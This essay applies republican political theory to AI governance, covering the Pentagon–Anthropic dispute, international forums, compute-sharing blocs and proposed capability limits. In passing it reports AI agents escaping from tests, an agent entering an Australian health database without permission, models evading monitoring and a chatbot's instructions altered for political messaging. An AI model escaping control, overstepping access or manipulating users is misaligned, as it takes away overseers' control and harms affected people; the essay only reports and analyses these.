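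## What accountable states and alliances can do about AI power

Statist republicans think a country that depends on American AI can protect itself without a new authority above states. In their view, the American government would control American AI companies on behalf of its citizens. Other countries would argue with the American government in common forums and form alliances, while their parliaments monitored what ministers agreed to. Events in 2025 and 2026 show how well each part works.

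### Who controls the companies in the United States

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these restrictions and could not directly see how the department used the model.

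On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be labelled a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from the department and its contractors. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

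Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, though the department was free to choose another supplier. She also noted that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

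In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, a contractor that openly enforces limits on the use of its product is not a supply chain risk under the law.

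On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complained that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

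Republican theorists could reasonably side with either the department or Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses of its product. Bellamy ought to find this attractive, because nobody elected Anthropic and Americans who want to limit surveillance can do so through Congress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

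But the argument depends on how much the law covers. Anthropic told the department that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, first issued in 2012, which the department's leaders can rewrite without Congress's consent. A contract that allows all lawful uses therefore leaves the secretary in control wherever citizens' representatives have not passed a law. The best republican remedy would be a statute covering both surveillance and autonomous weapons. Without one, part of Americans' protection came from a company's terms of service, which the company could have dropped at any time.

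The courts did give the public some control. The government had to produce its reasons, and Lin found that they all came from a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions she was reviewing. Outsiders could also file briefs, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists some from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. This is close to Pettit's idea of citizens as editors.

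A smaller company might never have got that far. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. They may not have shared them, but a supplier that got most of its income from the department would also have had good reason to keep quiet.

The dispute did much less for foreigners, because Anthropic fought over the surveillance of Americans. The usage policy it had accepted for the military already permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Even if Anthropic wins in every court, a Brazilian will be no safer from an American agency that uses Claude. Statists expect this because American institutions answer to Americans, so they want Brazil to have allies and a voice in common forums.

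### Promises instead of laws

Four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the same administration. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary safety commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and the government was considering giving the accord legal force.

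Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms less kindly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This understates the value of the audits, because an outside auditor may find a problem that a company has missed or hidden. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary accord without breaking any AI law. A government that wants more from the company has to persuade or threaten it, and Hegseth's dealings with Anthropic are one example of such a threat.

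*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This flexibility is useful because models change faster than Congress legislates. By republican standards, though, case-by-case bargaining gives officials too much discretion, since they can overlook a friendly company's failures and punish an unfriendly one for the same failures.

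In September 2025, California instead required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Those fines are tiny for such companies, but legislators passed the rules in public, and a court can apply them to every large developer in the same way.

China's government controls its AI companies more tightly. Since 2023 it has required companies to register many public chatbots and pass a security assessment. It has plenty of power over Moonshot, but Chinese citizens cannot vote the government out or expect a court to overrule it on a matter like this. The United States and China host nearly all frontier AI, and the US government is imperfectly accountable to its citizens, while China's is hardly accountable at all.

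### What governments have agreed to in common forums

For a while, governments seemed to be converging on shared standards. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a broader statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

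The UN General Assembly set up two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all governments, with its first meetings assigned to Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI or can bind anyone. When the assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

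The panel could still help weak states. A country without a frontier developer has to learn what the models can do from the companies that sell them or the governments that host those companies. If its envoys can rely on an independent account instead, they can speak more frankly, which is what Pettit's straight-talk test is about.

Evidence alone rarely produces a binding rule, however. Scientific findings about the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals destroying it, but the treaty also had the support of the United States, the largest producer, whose manufacturers expected to sell substitutes. It also discouraged free-riding by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out.

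The American position on AI is nearly the opposite. On 19 November 2026, at a summit of Pacific Rim countries in Shenzhen, Trump told the other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that China's president, by contrast, called for cooperation on AI safety.

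Pettit would expect these statements to matter even if they were insincere. Other countries can now ask Xi Jinping which outside checks on Chinese laboratories he would accept. Trump gave them less to cite, but in the same speech he said that AI has "bad elements" that need very careful management. An American envoy can hardly claim after this that there is nothing to manage, but can still say that America will manage it alone, and no forum can stop that.

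Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further. Members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed in 2013 to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, but they did not decide to start drafting rules until November 2026. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments have not settled whether it will be binding. Anthropic therefore had no treaty on such weapons to cite when it refused in February 2026 to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare.

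The slowness comes partly from the convention's consensus rule, which lets every member block a text and which Bellamy would normally approve of. As with vetoes in the EU, the rule most helps states that can manage without an agreement. Delay harms a country with advanced autonomous weapons much less than one that might face them.

States have gotten around this problem before. In 1996 the same convention failed to ban antipersonnel landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to write a separate treaty, and they signed it the next year. More than 160 countries joined. The United States did not, but it has used almost no antipersonnel mines since 1991, which suggests that a standard can influence even a great power that rejects the treaty.

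That influence has weakened as the danger of war has grown. The United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. By the 1990s military planners saw mines as a minor weapon, but they expect autonomous weapons to become more important. A treaty on autonomous weapons that the leading military powers did not join would therefore probably restrain those powers less than the landmine treaty did.

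### What weaker states could build together

If the leading states will not accept common rules, weaker states can try to depend less on those states. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that countries bargaining alone with a hegemon "compete with each other to be the most accommodating". He wanted middle powers, countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China, to act together. On AI, he wanted them to avoid having to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data centres). *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes more specifically that such countries pool their money, talent and compute to develop advanced models.

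European countries already share some computing power. Finland and nine partners bought a supercomputer called LUMI with money from the EU, and it opened in 2022. Each partner gets computing time in proportion to what it paid. LUMI has almost 12,000 graphics processors, far fewer than a large American AI data centre. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five much bigger centres, each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

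Europe's satellite navigation system shows what a shared alternative can achieve. The American military runs GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. EU governments decided in 2002 to build their own system, Galileo, despite American objections. If the United States switched off GPS over Europe now, ships and phones there could use Galileo instead. But Galileo only began offering services in December 2016, and an AI system that took a group of countries 14 years to build would be badly outdated by the time it was finished.

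### Ten states and one supplier

A simple calculation shows when such an alternative would be worth building. Suppose ten states use one company's AI, and access is worth 10 points to each. When the contracts come up for renewal, the company adds an all-or-nothing demand that would do each state 4 points of harm, such as an exemption from its privacy law. A state acting alone accepts, because accepting leaves it with 6 points and refusing leaves it with none.

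Now suppose the states share a fallback system worth 8 to each. A state that refuses the demand and switches loses only 2, while one that accepts loses 4. All ten can refuse, and the company would do better to drop the demand than lose them as customers.

The fallback costs 30 to build, and the states that pay for it share the cost equally.

| States that pay | Cost to each | What each has left if the company drops its demand |
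|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 7 | 4.29 | 5.71 |
| 1 | 30.00 | −20.00 |

A state that gives in has 6. The bloc can survive two free-riders but not three, because the seven remaining members would each lose more by funding the fallback than by giving in to the demand.

States will be tempted to free-ride if the company drops its demand on all of them, including those that don't pay for the system. Members can remove much of this temptation by reserving the system for states that pay, as LUMI's partners do. A state that stays out then saves 3 but faces the company's demand alone, which costs it 4.

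Even with the fallback, members would still accept any demand that cost them less than 2, because switching would cost more. A shrewd company would therefore reduce its demand from 4 to, say, 1.9. Each member would have paid 3 to save 2.1, and would be worse off than if it had given in at the start. Members would recover their spending only if the system lasted at least two such renewals.

The members also have to believe that the company will back down. If it does not, they use the fallback and have 5 points left after paying for it, again less than if they had given in. A finance ministry might reject the project on these figures. Republicans would be more willing to fund it, because they value being able to refuse as well as the points they save by refusing.

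Because AI improves quickly, the fallback would have to keep improving too. It protects its users against a demand that would leave them worse off by 4 only while it is worth more than 6 to them. A system that starts at 8 could fall below 6 within a couple of years if a ministry's work came to require newer models.

Open-weight models make the plan cheaper, because a bloc can download one and spend its money mainly on machines to run it. If that halved the cost to 15, four states could afford the system at 3.75 each. A bloc of four would also be much easier to organise than a bloc of ten, because fewer governments would have to agree.

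### What a bloc could bargain with

The United States has a good deal of power over a fallback that runs on American chips. American officials could not easily take away machines already in Finland, but they could refuse licences for replacements. Members would need something to offer or withhold in return.

Some middle powers have suppliers of things that AI companies need and cannot get elsewhere, which gives these states bargaining power, much as ore deposits do for mining countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies produce most of the fast memory that AI chips use, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the chips themselves.

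Using that power would be dangerous for them. South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. It may have agreed with some of the security arguments, but refusing would have been very damaging either way.

The EU has a different asset, a market of about 450 million people. Its AI Act imposes safety and transparency duties on the developers of the most capable models, wherever they are based, and allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Companies can respond by withholding their products, as Meta did in July 2024 when it said it would not release a coming model in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The EU can risk this more easily than a country of five million people could,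 because few companies can give up the whole European market for long.

Even so, the EU has made concessions when the United States linked AI to other issues. In July 2025 it accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports, and the following month it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. European governments disagreed about whether to retaliate, and they also needed American help for Ukraine. Because the United States could make refusal hurt the EU in several ways at once, a fallback for AI alone would not have been enough.

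### What parliaments can find out

The tariff deal also shows that parliaments have power when a deal requires a law. Lowering European tariffs on American goods required one, so the European Parliament had a vote. In January 2026 it suspended work on that law after Trump threatened new tariffs on European countries that opposed his plans for Greenland. The parliament had no vote on the statement about buying chips because the statement didn't require a law.

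Governments can avoid scrutiny by choosing the form of an agreement. In Britain, ministers must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it, but this rule does not apply to a memorandum of understanding. The government signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July, and published both. Neither is legally binding, yet a ministry that reorganised its work around one company's model could become dependent on it without Parliament voting on the arrangement.

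Secret agreements could also destroy a bloc. Suppose the company in the example privately offers three of the ten governments early access to a model that finds software flaws, provided that each stays out of the shared system and keeps the offer secret. Each minister can defend the offer as good for national security. But if all three accept, the seven remaining states face a cost of 4.29 each, and the project fails. The parliaments of those seven states never learn why, because other countries' ministers made the decisive agreements.

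A parliament that insisted on seeing any agreement limiting the country's choice of suppliers would therefore protect its allies as well as its voters.

Some details would have to stay secret, since publishing a list of unrepaired software flaws would help attackers. Germany's parliament faced a similar problem during the euro crisis, and gave nine members the power to approve urgent or confidential rescue measures on behalf of the rest. In February 2012 the constitutional court ruled that most of this arrangement violated the other members' rights. The court let the nine decide alone only on buying bonds in the open market, where advance publicity could have defeated the purpose.

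The same principle would work for AI contracts. A small committee could examine the software flaws in private, while the whole parliament saw the contract's price, its length and any promise not to use a rival supplier. The committee would need its own technical staff so that it didn't depend on the ministry or the supplier to explain what it was reading.

The United States is moving AI policy closer to its intelligence agencies. In October 2026 Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Intelligence officials are well placed to judge some of AI's dangers. But they are used to working in secret, and most members of Congress do not sit on the committees that oversee them.

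The Anthropic dispute was unusually open. Hegseth's department had published its demand for contracts that allow any lawful use, and newspapers reported on the negotiations. But only a lawsuit put the emails between Amodei and the department into a court record, where Lin could compare what officials had said in private with the reasons they gave later. If Anthropic had signed, few people outside the company and the department would have seen those emails. Brazil's or Malaysia's parliament could not have demanded them, even if the agreement affected its citizens.

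## What citizens acting across borders could add to an agreement on AI limits

In late 2026 two leading American companies began to discuss in public how capable they should let AI become. Brazilians and Malaysians have no part in this discussion so far either, though its outcome may affect them more than the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Statists would want governments to take over the discussion. Bohman would want citizens of many countries to join it directly, so his view needs evidence that these citizens could do something their governments could not.

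### The limit that two companies are discussing

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) exceeds human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. A company could pass each threshold only after showing it had enough safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman fear even a well-meaning system could escape control if nobody understood it.

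Their suggested measure is *perplexity*. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a word in a huge amount of text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, called the loss, which falls as models improve. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the losses below. The perplexities are calculated from them, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

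| Stage | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| Models start solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| OpenAI expects the next jump in ability | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the next jump could bring better methods for training AI, partly discovered by AI, as early as 2027.

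Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's losses and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. One is that it ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

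Kaplan also thinks a company could train a model so that its loss looked worse while its abilities stayed the same. A limit on the first stage of training would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that badly designed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also mentions the worry that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would therefore also track what models can do after training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

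These objections are convincing, but better measures would still leave a political problem. Each company now measures loss on its own private code, so the figures are not comparable and outsiders cannot check them. An outside body could keep a secret set of text and test every company's models on it. Somebody would have to choose that body, set the limit and punish companies that cheated. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say what the first limit would be, who would check it or what the penalty would be. They say society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but not how it should decide.

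OpenAI said in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but that "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism". In *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026), it gave governments a larger role and wanted the United States to lead. Anthropic's Amodei went further in November by asking for American legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's five principles, which include outside testing, evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without people. Amodei would let American states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause carelessly.

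Americans would gain some control under Amodei's plan, since they elect Congress. People elsewhere would depend on Congress to consider their interests. Even Americans have reason to be wary of a plan first drafted within the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei called for a slower race while his own company was winning it. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* endorses a balance of power in which no "small set of actors, can dominate the rest". That is a republican aim, but a few companies that decided the limit among themselves would be such a set.

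### Two drafts of the same agreement

Neither Bellamy nor Bohman has drafted an agreement on AI capability. The two drafts in this table were written for this report, based on their general principles, with details such as the number of signatures added to make them concrete.

| | As Bellamy would draft it | As Bohman would draft it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a member? | Democratic states, which make a separate treaty with China | States, cities that host data centres, and a chamber of citizens chosen by lot from all countries |
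| Who can put an item on the agenda? | Any member government, or a quarter of the national parliaments | The same bodies, the citizens' chamber, or a million people from at least ten countries |
| Who decides? | Governments unanimously, each with a mandate from its parliament | Governments and the citizens' chamber, which must both agree to loosen the limit |
| Who can complain? | Member governments; citizens go through their own parliament | Anyone affected, including people whose state has not joined |
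| Who enforces? | Each state on its own territory, with joint inspectors | The same states, but an independent panel can order an inspection after a complaint |
| Who can leave? | Any state, after notice and a vote in its parliament | Any state, but its people can still complain about companies in the remaining members |

The most useful difference between the two drafts is probably the right to complain. In a lawsuit that began in November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission. Under Bellamy's draft, a patient worried about her records would write to her member of parliament, and the Australian government would decide whether to complain. It might choose not to because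 Australia depends on the United States for its defence. Under Bohman's draft, the patient could complain to the panel herself.

China is a problem for both drafts. A limit that did not cover Chinese companies would be much less useful, and American companies would resist it. But under Bellamy's separate treaty, Chinese citizens would have no control over their government's part in it. Bohman's draft would give them seats in the citizens' chamber. If its 1,000 seats matched world population, about 170 members would come from China and 40 from the United States. But the Chinese members could face punishment at home for contradicting their government, so their seats might only give Beijing extra votes.

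Both drafts would need a rule for when governments disagree. The United States would surely want the limit to expire each year unless every government renewed it, so that one ambitious country could free its own companies by refusing to renew it. Bohman's chamber would add a second veto against loosening the limit, but that veto helps only if the limit stays in force by default.

The chamber also faces Lafont's objection again, that a decision needs an electorate and somebody has to choose it. Seats could be allocated by population, but people in Denmark could then expect fewer than one in a thousand. Random selection also means that nobody can vote a member out. The chamber's veto over governments is therefore harder to justify than its power to start deliberation, which Bohman treats as the minimum of freedom, and his case for the chamber would have to rest mainly on that power.

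### Consultations that left the decision to others

Citizens have already raised the question of limiting AI across borders. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed. Thirteen months later, OpenAI proposed much looser limits. The signatories may have helped to make a limit respectable, though the escapes of AI agents from tests in 2026 probably influenced the companies more.

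Organised deliberation has had less effect on what governments do. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, nonprofits and research institutes ran an online consultation in which more than 10,000 people proposed measures and voted on one another's. Governments then negotiated the summit's statement among themselves.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, now runs regular rounds of consultation called Global Dialogues, each with about a thousand people from some 70 countries. They answer questions about AI, write down their views and vote on what others have written. This is closer to an opinion poll than to a debate. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a slower method. In 2025 it ran a forum on AI agents with Meta and several other companies. Participants in the United States and India read a briefing, talked in small groups online and questioned experts. They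 answered the same questions before and after, so the organisers could see whether discussion had changed participants' views.

The clearest effect came from an exercise that OpenAI ran itself. In August 2025 it published judgements by more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should answer difficult requests. It compared these with its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave, then changed some passages and rejected other suggestions. People abroad therefore influenced a rule that affects hundreds of millions of users. But republicans would still call this domination, because OpenAI chose the questions and the changes and could have ignored every judgement.

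A capability limit would be a much harder test of such consultations. A company loses little by changing how a chatbot handles a delicate request, but if it delayed a model by a year, it could lose billions of dollars and its lead. None of these exercises gave participants a share in a decision like that.

### What a lawsuit can start

A court has to respond to citizens' complaints, which a company can ignore. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking an order barring them from developing more advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and call five practices unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves. They quote the companies' leaders at length,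 including Amodei, who has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was filed. Before a judge considers the danger, the plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, as this law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time spent responding to a practice as such a loss, which helps nonprofits, but people who only fear a disaster still have no claim under this law.

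The suit lets people outside government put a question on an agenda that the companies do not control, as Bohman wants. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes similar actions by American states. Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked a judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued in October, and California's attorney general followed on 16 November. The federal government has declined to regulate AI on a large scale, so the peoples of individual states are using their own laws. Bohman's theory predicts this benefit of divided authority better than Bellamy's. If Congress took away the states' powers over AI, the benefit would disappear, as Birmingham's minimum wage did.

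The effect of the lawsuits is less clear. After Florida's September request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume without more safeguards. But Altman and Brockman link the pause to an agent that escaped from a test, so the company might have paused without the request.

The lawsuits are also American, although the harm is not confined to the United States. The nonprofits cite the Australian database, but no Australian is among the plaintiffs. A foreigner can sometimes sue a company in its home country. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE over a melting glacier above his town. In May 2025 a German court rejected his claim because the flood risk to his house was too small, but it held that large polluters can in principle be liable for such harm abroad. He needed nearly ten years and the support of a German environmental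 group to obtain that ruling.

A treaty can make complaints easier. Under the Aarhus Convention of 1998, which covers public access to environmental information and justice, any member of the public can complain to an independent committee that a state is breaking the rules. In 2008 ClientEarth, an environmental organisation, complained that the EU gave people too little access to its courts. The committee agreed in 2017. The EU first resisted the finding but changed its law in 2021, so that more people could ask EU institutions to review their own decisions. The committee could not force the EU to comply, so the change is good evidence for Bohman's draft. But thirteen years would be far too slow for AI, and the EU cares more about its reputation for following international law than some of the governments that matter here do.

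### Small towns that could say no

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The measures proposed various restrictions on construction, and voters sided against the industry on nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained of higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

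These towns are demoi in Bohman's sense, and their members both debated the issue and decided it. The electorate was easy to define because the people who live beside a data centre have to put up with it. That answers Lafont's question for building data centres but not for limiting what AI models can do, since a model trained in Texas can affect someone in Lagos as much as someone in Dallas.

A town that refuses a data centre may only move it elsewhere, because the company can try the next town or another country. Towns are in much the same position as small countries competing over corporation tax. A town that refuses avoids the noise and water use but has no influence over what the company trains elsewhere. If enough towns refuse, construction gets slower and more expensive for everyone, which would delay more capable models without anyone having decided how capable they should be.

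The votes were not transnational either. Voters in ten states acted separately, under state laws that allowed them to, and a legislature that wanted data centres could often take the decision away from them. The votes are evidence that small publics will use a binding power over AI when they have one. Bohman's argument also requires publics in different countries to use such powers together.

### Who can open the door of a data centre

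Statists can object that this talk would be useless without inspectors. A company that wanted to break the limit secretly would need thousands of chips in a large building. A citizens' panel couldn't search that building, whether it was in Texas or Inner Mongolia, because only the state that controls the territory can force the owner to let inspectors in. Inspectors would also need the company's training records, since they can't see a model's loss by looking at the machines.

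The best transnational reply accepts that governments control access but separates the power to grant it from the power to decide when to request it. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. American officials had long doubted that anyone could reliably verify a ban on small tests. The private scientists needed the Soviet government's permission, but they collected data that helped to answer those doubts at a time when the two governments could not agree on such monitoring.

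Outsiders can learn a good deal about data centres without anyone's permission. Satellite images show new buildings and cooling equipment, and planning documents often show how much electricity a site will use. Employees can report a secret training run if the agreement protects them from dismissal. Two governments might well want to overlook each other's violations, since each would benefit from more capable AI. An independent panel could prevent such a deal by collecting evidence from many countries and demanding an inspection.

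Host towns could also help, because they have some territorial power. A town could approve a data centre on condition that the operator admits the agreement's inspectors. This would give the 41 votes a use beyond stopping construction. It would work only where national or state law lets towns set such conditions, and hardly at all in China, where the central government can overrule any city. Even in America, it would come too late for data centres that already have permits.

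So the reply shows how citizens could make inspections more honest, but not how they could replace either of the two governments whose territory holds most of the chips. If the United States or China refused to admit the inspectors, the panel could publish its suspicions but would have to rely on other states to act.

### Debating AI through AI

Bohman hoped that overlapping discussions on the internet would let citizens challenge distant authorities. The other objection is that people now hold part of those discussions with AI systems, or learn about the issues from them. Someone deciding whether to support a limit on OpenAI's models may well ask OpenAI's own ChatGPT for the arguments. A 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism found that 7 percent of people, and 15 percent of those under 25, got news from chatbots each week.

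The company behind a chatbot can influence millions of such answers by changing one set of instructions. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa when they asked about unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and corrected it. A slight preference for arguments against regulation would be much harder to notice than such clumsy interference.

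Chatbots can change people's minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 models about more than 700 political issues. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. The participants knew they were in a study, so the effects may be weaker in ordinary life. For a republican, though, the danger begins before a company uses this power, because people who depend on its product to form their opinions about the company are already in a weak position if they cannot check or replace that product.

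AI can also flood the channels that Bohman would open. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of them. Many used the same few texts, which made them easier to detect, but a language model could write each one differently.

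Bohman has a fairly good reply to the flooding. The EU checks the identities of people who sign a citizens' initiative, and an agreement on AI limits could require the same check for its million signatures. A chamber chosen by lot is even harder to flood, because nobody can join it by sending more messages. Its members could meet in person, without chatbots, and hear from experts on several sides.

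A more ambitious reply to company influence is that AI could help a transnational public as well as distort it. Ronzoni worries that citizens cannot keep watch on many institutions at once, and a cheap AI assistant that translates and summarises documents would make this easier. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements a divided group might accept and revises them after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Google DeepMind developed the system, and its parent company is one of those that a capability limit would bind.

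A transnational republican would therefore want the tools of debate to be under public control too. The citizens' chamber could run open-weight models on public computers, publish the models' instructions and let critics from several countries test them for bias. It could also require companies to disclose the instructions that govern political answers, as xAI began to do after the Grok affair. Disclosure would not reveal everything, because much of a model's behaviour comes from training. Competition also helps, since a person who distrusts ChatGPT's answer can compare it with Claude's or Kimi's. But the companies behind all three have something to lose from limits on frontier AI, so comparing their models' answers on that question could miss a bias they share.
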